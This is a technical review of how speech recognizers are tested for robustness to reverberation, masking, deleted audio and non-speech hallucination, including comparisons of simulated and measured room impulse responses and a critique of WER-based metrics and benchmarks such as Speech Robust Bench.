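Speech is harder to recognise farther from the speaker, even though RT60 is roughly the same everywhere in a room. The direct sound loses 6 dB each time the distance from the speaker doubles, while the reverberation is about equally strong throughout the room. The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) is the energy of the direct sound divided by the energy of everything that arrives later, in decibels. Direct and reverberant energy are equal at the critical distance, which is roughly √(A / 16π) metres for a source that radiates equally in all directions. In the example room with an RT60 of 0.34 seconds, this is 0.75 metres. A microphone half a metre from the speaker has a DRR of about +3.5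 dB, and one three metres away has −12 dB. With 10% absorption, both figures are nearly 5 dB lower.

Published DRRs are hard to compare because researchers define the direct sound differently. Goswami counts only a window of 2.5 milliseconds around the first arrival, whereas some others include reflections up to 50 milliseconds. The narrow window gives values below −100 dB for some simulated rooms in which the direct sound is very weak. A related measure, C50, compares the energy in the first 50 milliseconds with the energy after that, so it doesn't require isolating the direct sound.

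### The image-source method

Measuring an RIR takes a loudspeaker, a microphone and access to the room, so many testers calculate it instead. The usual method uses mirrored sources, an idea that goes back at least to 1930, according to Acoustics Today (2020). Allen and Berkley's 1979 paper from Bell Laboratories, *Image method for efficiently simulating small-room acoustics*, made it popular.

Sound reflected from a wall reaches the microphone as if it came from a mirror image of the speaker, as far behind the wall as the real speaker is in front of it. The length of the reflected path is the straight-line distance from this image to the microphone, and dividing it by the speed of sound gives the delay. The amplitude is inversely proportional to this distance, and each reflection also multiplies it by the wall's reflection coefficient β. If the wall absorbs a fraction α of the energy, β is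 √(1 − α).

In the example room with 30% absorption, suppose the speaker and the microphone are three metres apart and both two metres from the same wall. The image is two metres behind the wall, so it is four metres from the speaker, at right angles to the line between speaker and microphone. By Pythagoras' theorem, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres from the microphone. With sound travelling at 343 metres per second and β = √0.7 ≈ 0.84, the two paths are as follows:

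| Path | Length | Delay | Relative amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 m | 8.7 ms | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| One reflection | 5 m | 14.6 ms | 0.84/5 ≈ 0.17 |

The reflection arrives 5.8 milliseconds after the direct sound at half its amplitude, or 6 dB lower. At 16,000 samples per second, the delay is 93 samples.

The other walls, the floor and the ceiling also produce images, and each image has images of its own, which represent sound that has bounced more than once. The number of images grows roughly with the cube of the RIR's length. For a small office, Allen and Berkley counted 585 images in the first 64 milliseconds and 37,500 in the first 256.

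The reverberation times of their simulated rooms agreed well with Carl Eyring's formula, which replaces the average absorption α in Sabine's formula with −ln(1 − α). For the example room, this gives 0.29 seconds instead of 0.34. A tester who chooses the absorption with Sabine's formula may therefore get a somewhat shorter RT60 than intended, so measuring RT60 on the finished RIR is better.

The method is still in use. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to simulate reverberation times from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds.

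### What the method leaves out

Allen and Berkley's simulated room is an empty box, with no furniture to block or scatter sound. Each wall reflects all frequencies equally, whereas a real carpet absorbs high frequencies much more than low ones. The simulated speaker radiates sound equally in all directions, although a real voice is stronger in front of the mouth than behind the head. Later versions of the method can include some of these effects, such as absorption that varies with frequency.

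Treating sound as rays also leaves out diffraction (the bending of sound around obstacles) and resonances, which strengthen some low frequencies and weaken others. Tang, Meng and Manocha (2019), in *Low-frequency Compensated Synthetic Impulse Responses for Improved Far-field Speech Recognition*, show an example in which the measured response varies strongly with frequency below 1,000 Hz while the simulated one is nearly flat.

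Wave-based simulators include these effects because they solve the wave equation directly, but they need far more computation at high frequencies. *Training DeepFilterNet with Accurate Room Acoustic Simulations Improves Single-Channel Speech Enhancement* (2026) explains that hybrid simulators use the wave equation up to a chosen frequency and rays above it. Mullins and colleagues switched at 5,000 Hz.

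Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, measured 72 RIRs in two rooms and simulated the same rooms with one wave-based and two ray-based methods. They used the measured and simulated RIRs to evaluate two programs that remove reverberation and one that estimates a speaker's distance. For a neural network that removes reverberation, sound-quality scores from the wave-based simulation had a correlation of 0.92 with those from the measured rooms. The correlations for the two ray-based simulations were 0.68 and 0.28.

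The wave-based simulation also had the most accurate loudspeaker model, so wave effects may not explain the whole difference. None of the programs was a speech recognizer. All four researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells the wave-based simulator.

### Measured and simulated rooms

Measured RIRs capture everything that a room does to sound, but only for a few rooms. One of the larger collections, BUT ReverbDB, has about 1,400 RIRs from nine rooms. It also includes LibriSpeech recordings played through loudspeakers and re-recorded in the same rooms. Tang and colleagues report almost the same recognition results on the re-recorded speech as on speech convolved with the measured RIRs and mixed with noise from the rooms. Convolution therefore seems accurate enough, at least for a loudspeaker that stays in one place. It is less clear how accurate a simulated RIR has to be.

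*A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) compared measured and simulated RIRs as training material. The study used 325 measured RIRs from three older databases and 60,000 simulated with the image-source method, 100 in each of 600 rooms. The rooms ranged from 1 to 50 metres in length and width, with absorption coefficients between 0.2 and 0.8.

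The team trained recognizers on telephone conversations, with or without added reverberation, and tested them on real recordings made at a distance from the speaker. The WER was 56.3% after training on the original telephone speech alone. Adding a copy of the speech reverberated with measured RIRs lowered it to 38.6%. With simulated RIRs, it was 39.4% for small rooms, 40.4% for medium ones and 41.3% for large ones. When the team also added noises from particular points in the room, the difference between measured and simulated RIRs almost disappeared, with WERs of 34.7% and 34.9%.

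These RIRs and noises are available under the Apache 2.0 licence as OpenSLR's *Room Impulse Response and Noise Database*. The measured RIRs from the *RWCP Sound Scene Database* date from 1998 to 2000. Shah and colleagues use both the measured and the simulated RIRs in Speech Robust Bench. Because the collection was made for training, a recognizer may already have been trained on speech in the same rooms that a benchmark uses to test it.

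Tang and colleagues found a larger difference. They trained recognizers on LibriSpeech with added noise and either measured or simulated RIRs, then tested them on speech with other measured RIRs. The WER was 11.8% after training with measured RIRs and 15.6% after training with simulated ones. Correcting the frequency balance of the simulated RIRs lowered the latter to 14.2%.

The two studies may disagree because of how they chose the rooms. Tang and colleagues divided the RIRs from BUT ReverbDB at random, so the measured training RIRs came largely from the same rooms as the test RIRs. Ko and colleagues tested on recordings from a different source, so their measured RIRs had no such advantage. *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset* (2018), which introduced BUT ReverbDB, also found that matching the rooms helps. A limited number of measured RIRs chosen to resemble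 the target environment worked about as well as a large number of simulated ones.

An RIR that is good enough for training may not be good enough for testing, because a test has to give the right error rate. Training only has to make the recognizer tolerant of reverberation, and variety may make up for inaccuracy. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) compared measured and simulated RIRs for testing. The team measured 44 RIRs in one office with bare walls, with furniture and with absorbing panels, which gave reverberation times of about 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 seconds, and then reproduced the office with a hybrid simulator. Across 15 leading recognizers, the average WER was 29.0% with the measured RIRs and 27.7% with the simulated ones.

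| Study | Use of the RIRs | WER, measured | WER, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Training, no added noise | 38.6% | 39.4% to 41.3% |
| Ko and colleagues | Training, with noise from points in the room | 34.7% | 34.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Training, with noise | 11.8% | 15.6% (14.2% after correction) |
| Saini and colleagues | Testing | 29.0% | 27.7% |

This is good evidence for hybrid simulation, although it comes from a single office and most of the authors work for Treble Technologies. For individual recognizers, the measured WER was between 2.5 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the simulated WER, so two recognizers with similar scores could rank in a different order under simulation. The comparison did not include the simpler image-source method, which many robustness tests use.

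The REVERB challenge of 2014 compared artificially reverberant speech with speech recorded in a real room. The artificial recordings combined read newspaper sentences with measured RIRs and recorded noise, at an SNR of about 20 dB. They covered three rooms, with reverberation times of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, and speaker-to-microphone distances of 0.5 and 2 metres. For the real recordings, people read the same sentences in another room, with an RT60 of 0.7 seconds, either about 1 metre or more than 2.5 metres from the microphones. *Summary of the REVERB challenge*, the organizers' slides by Kinoshita, Delcroix and colleagues, reports a very strong correlation between scores on the artificial and real recordings across the 49 recognition systems.

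A test can rank systems correctly and still give the wrong error rates. The best systems in the challenge had clearly different WERs on the real recordings and on the artificial ones most like them. The speakers differed as well as the room. A strong recognizer had a WER of 6.9% on headset recordings of the people in the real room and 3.5% on the clean speech used to make the artificial recordings, so the people in the real room were harder to recognize even without reverberation.

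### Trimming, alignment and loudness

Two testers can produce different recordings from the same speech and the same RIR, partly because convolving with a long RIR is slow and simulators often cut off the end of the tail. *Generation of Large-Scale Simulated Utterances in Virtual Rooms to Train Deep-Neural Networks* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google used simulated rooms to train the recognizer of its Google Home speaker. *Efficient Implementation of the Room Simulator* (2017) reports that cutting the tail where it had fallen 20 dB below the peak did not reduce recognition accuracy, but cutting more did. If RT60 is one second, the tail takes about a third of a second to fall by 20 dB, so cutting it there removes most of its length. A test should therefore state the RT60 of the RIR after trimming.

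Convolution also makes the recording longer and delays the speech by the travel time of the direct sound, about 29 milliseconds for 10 metres. Measured RIRs can contain a further delay from the equipment. If the tester cuts the result to the original length, the last word may lose its ending and be scored as a deletion. Tang and colleagues shifted the reverberant speech so that it started at the same time as the original, because misalignment can raise the WER. Alignment is especially important in training, where each moment of sound has to match the right part of the transcript. In testing, the delay does little harm if the tester keeps the whole recording.

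An RIR can also make speech louder or quieter. Goswami scaled 500 reverberant recordings to the same loudness and got a WER of 8.0%, against 7.7% for the full set of 1,500 without scaling. The difference is well within the margin of error. The loudness of the speech matters more when the tester also adds noise at a fixed level, because it then changes the SNR.

After choosing an SNR, testers still have to decide how much of the reverberation counts as speech. Saini and colleagues counted all the reverberant speech, including the late tail, while the REVERB challenge counted only the direct sound and the reflections in the first 50 milliseconds. If the late tail has as much energy as everything before it, counting the tail gives an SNR 3 dB higher for the same recording.

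### Error rates in reverberant rooms

Goswami tested Whisper small on 1,500 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a simulated RIR applied. The simulated reverberation raised the WER from 5.2% to 7.7%. The WER was about 6% for RT60s between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds and about 10% for those between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. When the DRR was above 10 dB, the WER was close to that of the original recordings. It was highest when a long RT60 coincided with a low DRR, a combination one would expect far from the speaker in a room with hard walls.

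The 2.5-point increase is small, partly because many of the simulated rooms were only mildly reverberant, with an average RT60 of 0.44 seconds across the collection. Training also makes a large difference. A recognizer in *SoundSpaces 2.0* (2022) had a WER of 2.4% on clean speech and 29.1% with measured RIRs, and it improved greatly after further training with synthetic RIRs. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a recognizer trained only on clean speech had a WER of 74.0% in reverberation and noise.

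*Whisper-RIR-Mega*, a second paper by Goswami (2026), reports that larger Whisper models are less sensitive to reverberation. Reverberation raises the reported WER by 15.5 points for the smallest model and 2.3 for large-v3. However, the reported rates are most likely the percentage of recordings with at least one error, not word error rates. The paper gives Whisper small a WER of 35.9% on clean LibriSpeech, about seven times the figure in Goswami's other study, although only 2% of the characters are wrong. All ten reported rates also correspond to whole numbers of recordings out of the 1,600 in the test.

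The paper also reports character error rates, which rose by 3.8 points for the smallest model, 0.5 for medium and 1.4 for large-v3, so larger models were not consistently less affected. The paper calls its RIRs real, but they come from a collection that the author describes elsewhere as simulated.

Both tests use LibriSpeech, so prior exposure to the recordings may help some recognizers, as Lebryk and colleagues found for public test sets. Saini and colleagues avoided this problem by recording 15 new speakers and keeping the test recordings private. They recorded the speakers in a room without echoes, then placed the voices in 14 simulated furnished rooms, at distances from 0.3 to 13.8 metres, with an average RT60 of about 0.6 seconds. They also added one or two noise sources to each scene and convolved each source with its own RIR, since the sound of a television, for example, echoes in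 a room too.

| Condition | Average WER of 15 recognizers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech, no room or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% and 5.4% |
| Room, SNR of at least 14 dB | 10.1% | 6.7% and 15.1% |
| Room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% and 29.5% |
| Room, SNR of at most 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% and 57.0% |

The recognizers were almost equally accurate on the original speech, but in the noisiest rooms the worst made twice as many errors as the best. The WER roughly doubled from each condition to the next. The first increase combines the effects of the room and mild noise, so it is only an upper limit on the effect of reverberation alone.

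Conversely, Goswami's study added white noise at an SNR of 10 to 15 dB to reverberant speech, which raised the WER to 31%, but did not test the same noise without reverberation. Neither experiment can therefore show whether noise and reverberation together cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects.

People also move while they talk, which changes the RIR. Saini and colleagues simulated this by gradually changing the RIR along a path through the room. At similar SNRs, the average WER was 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than for a speaker who stood still, a small increase compared with the effect of noise.

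## Masking by other sounds and deletion of audio

Noise and reverberation make speech harder to recognize, but the speech is still in the recording, and a recognizer may be able to pick it out. Other robustness tests delete parts of the speech, so the recognizer can only infer a deleted word from what is left. Researchers often call this deletion "masking", although in hearing science the word means that one sound makes another harder to hear.

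### Energetic and informational masking

Brungart's *Informational and energetic masking effects in multitalker speech perception* distinguishes two ways one voice can obscure another. Energetic masking occurs when both voices have energy in the same critical band (a narrow range of frequencies that the ear processes together) at the same time, making part of the speech inaudible. Informational masking occurs when both voices are audible but the listener can't separate them.

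Brungart (2001), in *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers*, played listeners a target phrase and a competing phrase at various SNRs, with the competing voice counted as the noise. Both phrases had the form "Ready Baron, go to blue five now", and listeners had to report the colour and number spoken by the voice that used a particular call sign. A listener who cannot hear the target has to guess among 32 combinations of colour and number, while one who confuses the voices reports the combination the other talker said.

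Most of the masking was informational. Listeners did best when the two talkers were a man and a woman, and worst when the same person had recorded both phrases. Below 0 dB, performance generally levelled off, and sometimes improved as the target became quieter. Energetic masking can't explain the improvement, because the competitor covers more of a quieter target. The difference in loudness probably helped listeners tell which voice to follow.

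In *Isolating the energetic component of speech-on-speech masking with ideal time-frequency segregation*, Brungart, Chang and colleagues measured energetic masking alone by dividing the spectrogram of a mixture into small patches and keeping only those in which the target was strong enough relative to the other voices. This method requires separate recordings of the target and the competing voices, so it can be used in the laboratory but not to clean up a real recording.

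Kidd and Conroy (2023), in *Auditory Informational Masking*, describe what happens when researchers put the removed sound back. They start with surviving patches of target speech, taken from noise or from among other voices, that listeners understand equally well. Restoring the noise makes listening harder by the equivalent of about 4 dB, and restoring the voices by about 30 dB, although the audible parts of the target are about the same. The masking also depends on whether the competing speech is intelligible. Playing its words backwards leaves the energetic masking roughly unchanged but can make the speech much less distracting.

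### Listening in the gaps

In *Interactions between listening effort and masker type*, Brungart, Iyer and colleagues report that people with normal hearing usually understand speech better against one irrelevant talker than against noise at the same SNR. The SNRs used to make listeners mishear words in *Discovering consistent word confusions in noise* fit this pattern, at −5 to −13 dB for a competing talker but 0 to −4 dB for steady noise with the frequency balance of speech.

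A single competing voice can cover less of the target speech than steady noise at the same SNR, because the voice has gaps. Suppose a steady noise has a power of 1, while a competing talker is silent half the time and has a power of 2 otherwise. Both have the same average power, and therefore the same SNR, but the talker leaves half of the target speech uncovered. Kidd and Conroy's 30 dB is consistent with this, because it measures how much competing voices reduce intelligibility beyond the effect of covering the target speech.

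Adding talkers to background babble fills in its quiet gaps. Simpson and Cooke (2005), in *Consonant identification in N-talker babble is a nonmonotonic function of N*, asked listeners to identify consonants between vowels at a fixed SNR while varying the number of background talkers. Performance was worst with 6 to 128 talkers. In noise that copied only the babble's changes in loudness, performance fell gradually as the number of talkers rose, so the actual voices must have added some difficulty.

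In *A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise*, Martin Cooke tested whether glimpses, the audible patches that Katkov and colleagues counted, contain enough information to identify consonants. He adapted a speech recognizer to work with incomplete spectrograms and compared it with listeners in 12 masking conditions. The glimpses were sufficient, and the proportion of the spectrogram they covered predicted intelligibility well. The model matched listeners closely when the local SNR threshold for a glimpse was about 8 dB, but also when it was between −5 and −2 dB, so the experiment supports the importance of glimpses but does not settle how clear a glimpse has to be.

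*Neural Networks and Glimpses for Speech-in-Noise Understanding*, a student thesis by Peek, applied the idea of glimpsing to wav2vec 2.0. The recognizer's word accuracy rose with the proportion of speech glimpsed, and this proportion predicted accuracy better than the SNR did. If only the gaps in the masking sound matter, steady noise should be harder for a recognizer than one competing voice at the same SNR.

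Unlike steady noise, a competing voice contains words. Tóth, Cooke and Barker, in *Misperceptions arising from speech-in-babble interactions*, study errors in which listeners attribute audible pieces of the background speech to the target. A recognizer has a more basic problem, because it usually isn't told which voice to follow. If two people each say ten words and the recognizer transcribes all twenty correctly, scoring against one speaker's transcript gives ten insertions and a WER of 100%. Comparing WERs for steady noise and a competing voice at equal SNR therefore mixes errors from lost speech with errors from transcribing the other speaker. Scoring the output against both speakers' transcripts would help to separate the two.

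### Deleting, inserting and losing audio

Tests that cut or interrupt a recording also differ in whether any speech is lost:

| Procedure | Change to the recording | Speech lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk masking | Sets stretches of the waveform to zero | Yes, wherever a stretch contains speech |
| Silence injection | Inserts silence and moves the rest later | No |
| Noise gaps | Inserts noise between words | No |
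| Packet loss | Drops short pieces, as a poor connection does | Yes, though software may fill the holes |

Chunk masking multiplies each sample of the waveform by either 1 or 0, so the recording keeps its length. The damage depends on how the deleted audio is distributed as well as how much is deleted. In a ten-second recording of 20 words, deleting 20% in one piece removes about four whole words. Deleting the same amount in forty pieces of 50 milliseconds leaves at least part of nearly every word. The description of a test should therefore include the length and placement of the deleted pieces as well as the total percentage.

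Exact zeros are also an unusual input, because even a quiet room produces some sound. A stretch of zeros has no power, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software that computes the spectrogram has to substitute a minimum value. An abrupt cut in the middle of a vowel can also add a click. Some errors may come from these artefacts rather than from the missing speech.

Silence injection keeps every sample of the speech, as does inserting noise between words, a method used in the WildASR benchmark. Ginjala and colleagues tested both silence injection and chunk masking, but the error rates should be interpreted differently because a recognizer that fails after silence injection still had all the speech available.

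Internet calls commonly send sound in packets of about 20 milliseconds, and some can be lost on the way. With random packet loss of 10%, an average of five packets disappear each second, mostly one at a time. Real losses often come in bursts, and losing five packets in a row can remove a whole consonant. The receiving software usually tries to conceal a loss by repeating or extending the sound before it. A test that replaces packets with zeros therefore simulates a connection without concealment.

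SpecAugment, introduced by Daniel Park and colleagues at Google in 2019, also hides parts of the input, but it is a training method. It covers random blocks of the spectrogram, either all frequencies for a short time or a band of frequencies throughout, and slightly warps the timing. In their LibriSpeech experiments, one block could hide up to a second of speech. The training transcript stays complete, so the recognizer learns to output words even when part of their audio is hidden. This makes recognizers more accurate, but it may also make them more likely to guess. Chunk masking will also be closer to the training data of a recognizer trained this way.

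### Phonemic restoration

People also fill in missing speech, often without noticing, an effect called phonemic restoration. In 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren cut the first "s" out of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence and put a cough in its place. Of 20 listeners, 19 noticed no missing sound, and the other named the wrong sound. When Warren replaced the start of "wheel" with noise in a sentence that also mentioned an axle, all the listeners still wrote "wheel".

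In phonemic restoration, listeners hear a deleted speech sound as if it were still there when noise fills the gap. The noise has to be at least as loud as the surrounding speech, and the effect fails when the gap is about as long as a word. A loud cough could have covered an "s", so not hearing the "s" is no evidence that the speaker left it out. Listeners do notice a silent gap, which is evidence that the sound was left out.

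Phonemic restoration can make deletion seem like masking. The "s" was absent from the recording, but listeners responded as if the cough had covered it. Testers could check whether recognizers do the same by filling identical gaps with zeros in one version and noise in the other. Both versions would lose the same speech, so any difference in WER would come from the filling.

### The correct transcript of deleted speech

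Suppose a doctor says "take fifteen milligrams twice a day" and a tester silences "fifteen". The tester can score the output against what the doctor said or against what is still audible:

| Output | WER against the six words spoken | WER against the five words left |
|---|---|---|
| take milligrams twice a day | 17% (one deletion) | 0% |
| take fifty milligrams twice a day | 17% (one substitution) | 20% (one insertion) |
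| take fifteen milligrams twice a day | 0% | 20% (one insertion) |

Robustness tests normally keep the original transcript, as in the middle column. Leaving out the dose then counts as the same error as writing a wrong one, although a reader is more likely to notice a missing number than a wrong one. A lucky guess also counts as fully correct. Scoring against only the words that remain in the audio penalizes every guess, including those that almost any listener would make.

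It seems reasonable to count a restored word as robust recognition when the remaining sound and context leave only one plausible candidate, as with "legislatures". If several words would fit, as with the dose, the recognizer has made up a fluent answer, even if it happens to be right. WER does not distinguish these cases. A tester can at least report deletions and substitutions separately, and check how easily a language model predicts the missing words from the surrounding text.

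### Silenced numbers in public test sets

Lebryk and colleagues used numbers in their August 2026 experiments because the surrounding words rarely determine a number. They located each spoken number with alignment software and silenced it, normally with a margin of 120 milliseconds. They also silenced any repetition of the same number in the clip, and excluded "one" because it is often easy to predict. They counted how often each recognizer still produced the number given in the benchmark's transcript.

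On LibriSpeech, the top models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers. On VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, Cohere Transcribe recovered 27% of 92 numbers. Among the 62 hardest to predict from the text alone, it recovered 36%. If the model had relied on ordinary knowledge of language, it should have done worse on these harder numbers. On the same 62, Moonshine recovered none, and Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-ASR each recovered 7%.

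The researchers repeated the test on parliamentary speeches from June 2026, recorded after the models' training ended. This comparison used a different selection of numbers. Cohere's recovery rate was 18.5% on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new speeches. Most other models had low rates on both, and Canary-Qwen's was slightly higher on the new speeches (6.2%) than on VoxPopuli (5.1%).

The new speeches also contained different sentences, so the team had synthetic copies of the new speakers' voices read the VoxPopuli sentences. Cohere and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly more silenced numbers from the original recordings than from these copies. The words were identical, so something in the sound of the original recordings must have helped. Poor synthetic speech is an unlikely explanation, because audio in a stock synthetic voice increased Whisper's probability for the missing number by more than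 the original recordings did.

It is not clear how the models acquired this behaviour. In a widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models recovered no more numbers from these speakers than from the others. The evidence is strongest for a few models and rests on small samples, so it doesn't justify dismissing every good score on a public test set.

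Errors in the reference transcripts give a better idea of how much such behaviour can change a score. Roughly 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's transcripts appear to be wrong, so a perfect recognizer would have a WER of about 3%. Cohere reproduced 30% of these errors and Whisper large-v3 2%. If each reproduced error saves one word error, this lowers Cohere's WER by about 0.8 points relative to Whisper's (0.28 × 3%). That is about as large as the gap between the six best models on VoxPopuli, which had WERs of 5.4% to 5.8%, and all the others, which had 6.5% or more.

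Chunk masking on a public test set has the same weakness, because a recognizer that supplies the benchmark's answer for deleted speech appears robust.

### Text from recordings without speech

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any text is a hallucination. WER is undefined in this case because its denominator, the number of reference words, is zero. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) therefore uses the hallucination rate, the percentage of such recordings for which the recognizer outputs any text.

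In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds, after removing files labelled as containing voices or music. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, and a rarer one credited a subtitling community, which suggests that Whisper learned such phrases from video subtitles. The rate varied moderately by type of sound, from 31% for background environments to 49% for sounds of ambiguous origin.

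The length of the clip had a larger effect. The team cut or extended 200 non-speech clips to different lengths. It also added non-speech clips before, after or on both sides of 80 Common Voice recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. For the recordings with speech, it counted only loops and phrases from a list of common hallucinations, so these rates probably exclude some invented text.

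| Length of non-speech clip | Text from the clip alone | Detected hallucination when added to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% |

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, and Barański and colleagues suspect that the additional rules it applies to longer recordings contribute to the rise. Adding silence caused detected hallucinations in 17.1% of recordings, compared with 21.1% for other sounds. This test resembles silence injection, except that the silence was at the ends of the recordings rather than between words. Missing information can't explain these errors, because the speech was complete and Whisper had already transcribed it correctly.

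In this test, raising the number of candidate transcripts from one to five increased the share of recordings with detected hallucinations from 19.5% to 28.2%. Stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15% of the recordings, while loops stayed at about 15%. The wider search therefore did not reduce loops here, although Radford and colleagues found that beam search does.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 of 44% on clips from ESC-50 and 76% on clips from UrbanSound8K. The UrbanSound8K rate may be somewhat too high, because some of its clips of children playing and street music could contain real words. The much smaller Whisper small had rates of 24% on ESC-50 and 12% on UrbanSound8K, so a larger model does not necessarily hallucinate less on these sounds.

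The simplest remedy is to remove everything except speech before recognition. On a set of recordings with added sounds, Barański and colleagues lowered Whisper's WER from 104.8% to 8.0% with SileroVAD, a program that detects when someone is talking. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed the decoder's internal activations. They compared clips that produced text with clips that did not, found the directions in which the activations differed most, and removed the components along those directions whenever Whisper's estimated probability of no speech was at least 5%. This lowered the hallucination rate on ESC-50 from 44% to 8%.

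Filtering out invented text can also remove real speech, as chunk masking does. On a LibriSpeech validation set, the method made Whisper discard 1.85% of the recordings, and the WER rose from about 4% to 5.3%. Applying the change to every recording cut the hallucination rate on ESC-50 to 1.5%, but Whisper then discarded 9.7% of the LibriSpeech recordings.

Hallucination in silence may also affect some speakers more than others. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, which found more hallucinations in recordings with long pauses. People who pause longer may therefore get worse transcripts even when their words are clear. Silence injection can test this by lengthening the pauses in a recording without changing the speaker's words or voice.

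## How much error rises under degradation

Every robustness test produces at least two error rates, one for the original recordings and one for the degraded ones. Researchers combine them in several ways, and the choice can change which recognizer looks more robust.

### Absolute and relative increases

WER degradation is the WER in the degraded condition minus the WER in the clean condition. The relative increase divides this difference by the clean WER. The two measures rank a pair of recognizers differently in a test by Tay and colleagues, who added simulated reverberation to English sentences read aloud:

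| Recognizer | Clean WER | WER in reverberation | WER degradation | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.7 points | 64% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8% | 5.1% | 2.3 points | 82% |

Reverberation raised Qwen2-Audio's WER by more percentage points, but it raised GPT-4o Transcribe's by a larger factor because GPT-4o Transcribe started with a lower WER. GPT-4o Transcribe was more accurate both with and without reverberation, which neither the absolute nor the relative increase shows.

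Whether the absolute or relative increase in WER is the fairer measure depends on how the degradation causes errors. Suppose it destroys 5% of the words that a recognizer would otherwise get right. A recognizer with a clean WER of 2% then rises to 6.9%, and one at 10% rises to 14.5%. The absolute increases are 4.9 and 4.5 points, which correctly reflects that the damage was nearly equal. The relative increases are 245% and 45%, which makes the more accurate recognizer look far more fragile. But if the degradation multiplies every recognizer's errors by the same factor, the relative increase is the same for all of them. Real degradations probably do some of each, so it is safest to publish both the clean and degraded WERs, from which readers can calculate either measure.

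### Curves, thresholds and rare failures

A curve of WER against SNR or reverberation time shows where errors begin to climb and whether two recognizers change rank, which a test at a single severity level cannot show. In the simulated rooms of Saini and colleagues, average WER rose twice as much from the middle noise level to the loudest as from the mildest to the middle. When Radford and colleagues made pub noise louder, the ranking of Whisper and the recognizers they compared it with changed.

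Hearing researchers often reduce such a curve to one number, the speech reception threshold. *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures* (2020) defines it as the SNR at which recognition accuracy is 50%, so a lower threshold is better. If a recognizer gets 65% of the words right at 0 dB and 40% at −5 dB, linear interpolation gives a threshold of −3 dB.

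The threshold is useful for comparing people with machines, because both can take the same test and the result is in decibels. But a transcript with half its words missing or wrong is useless for most purposes, so for dictation, the SNR at which WER reaches 10% would be more informative. WER also counts inserted words, so a recognizer can get half the words right and still have a WER well above 50%. Testers therefore have to specify whether their threshold refers to correct words or to WER.

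None of these measures shows how the errors are spread over the recordings. The 90th-percentile error does so in part. It is the error rate that 90% of the recordings do not exceed. Here are three invented test sets, each with 100 recordings of 20 words and 100 errors in total:

| Distribution of the errors | Overall WER | 90th-percentile error |
|---|---|---|
| One in every recording | 5% | 5% |
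| Five in each of 20 recordings | 5% | 25% |
| Twenty in each of 5 recordings | 5% | 0% |

The overall WER is the same for every set, yet all the transcripts in the first set are usable and five in the last are worthless. The 90th percentile does not reveal those five because they fall in the worst tenth of the recordings, above the cutoff. To find collapses that rare, a tester needs the 99th percentile or a count of the recordings in which more than half the words are wrong.

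Rare failures can also distort an average. In *Too Good to Be True*, a study of speech in noise, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) report that loops gave Whisper a WER of more than 2,000% on some audio. They capped the WER of each recording at 100% before averaging. Across seven listening conditions, the cap raised the correlation between the average accuracy of a small English version of Whisper and that of human listeners from 0.50 to 0.99.

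### Speech Robust Bench

Shah and colleagues published Speech Robust Bench in 2024, so its results describe an older generation of recognizers. The benchmark has 114 scenarios. Some use natural recordings, such as accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. For others, the team altered clean audiobooks and TED talks with noise, echoes, filters, changes of speed and pitch, or small "adversarial" disturbances calculated to cause as many errors as possible. The team also tested synthetic voices reading the same texts, and compared results for men and women and for English and Spanish.

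The noise for each recording is a clip chosen at random from WHAM!, ESC-50, MS-SNSD or MUSAN. The paper's main text gives an SNR range of 10 to 40 dB, but its table of severity levels gives 0 to 30 dB. If the table is right, the loudest noise is as powerful as the speech, which is ten times the power that the main text implies. That level is within the range of the original WHAM! mixtures.

The room impulse responses (RIRs) come from Ko and colleagues. The simulated rooms have four severity levels, with average reverberation times of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds. The level of each measured RIR depends on an automatic estimate of how reverberant the speech sounds. A separate test adds distinct echoes delayed by 0.125 to 1 second.

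Before averaging across scenarios, Shah and colleagues divide each WER degradation by an estimate of how much the alteration lowered the quality of the speech, so a ten-point rise counts for more when the damage is slight. The estimate comes from PESQ and DNSMOS, two programs that predict listeners' ratings. PESQ compares the altered recording with the original, while DNSMOS rates the altered recording alone. The team rescales the results to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, with higher scores for greater damage.

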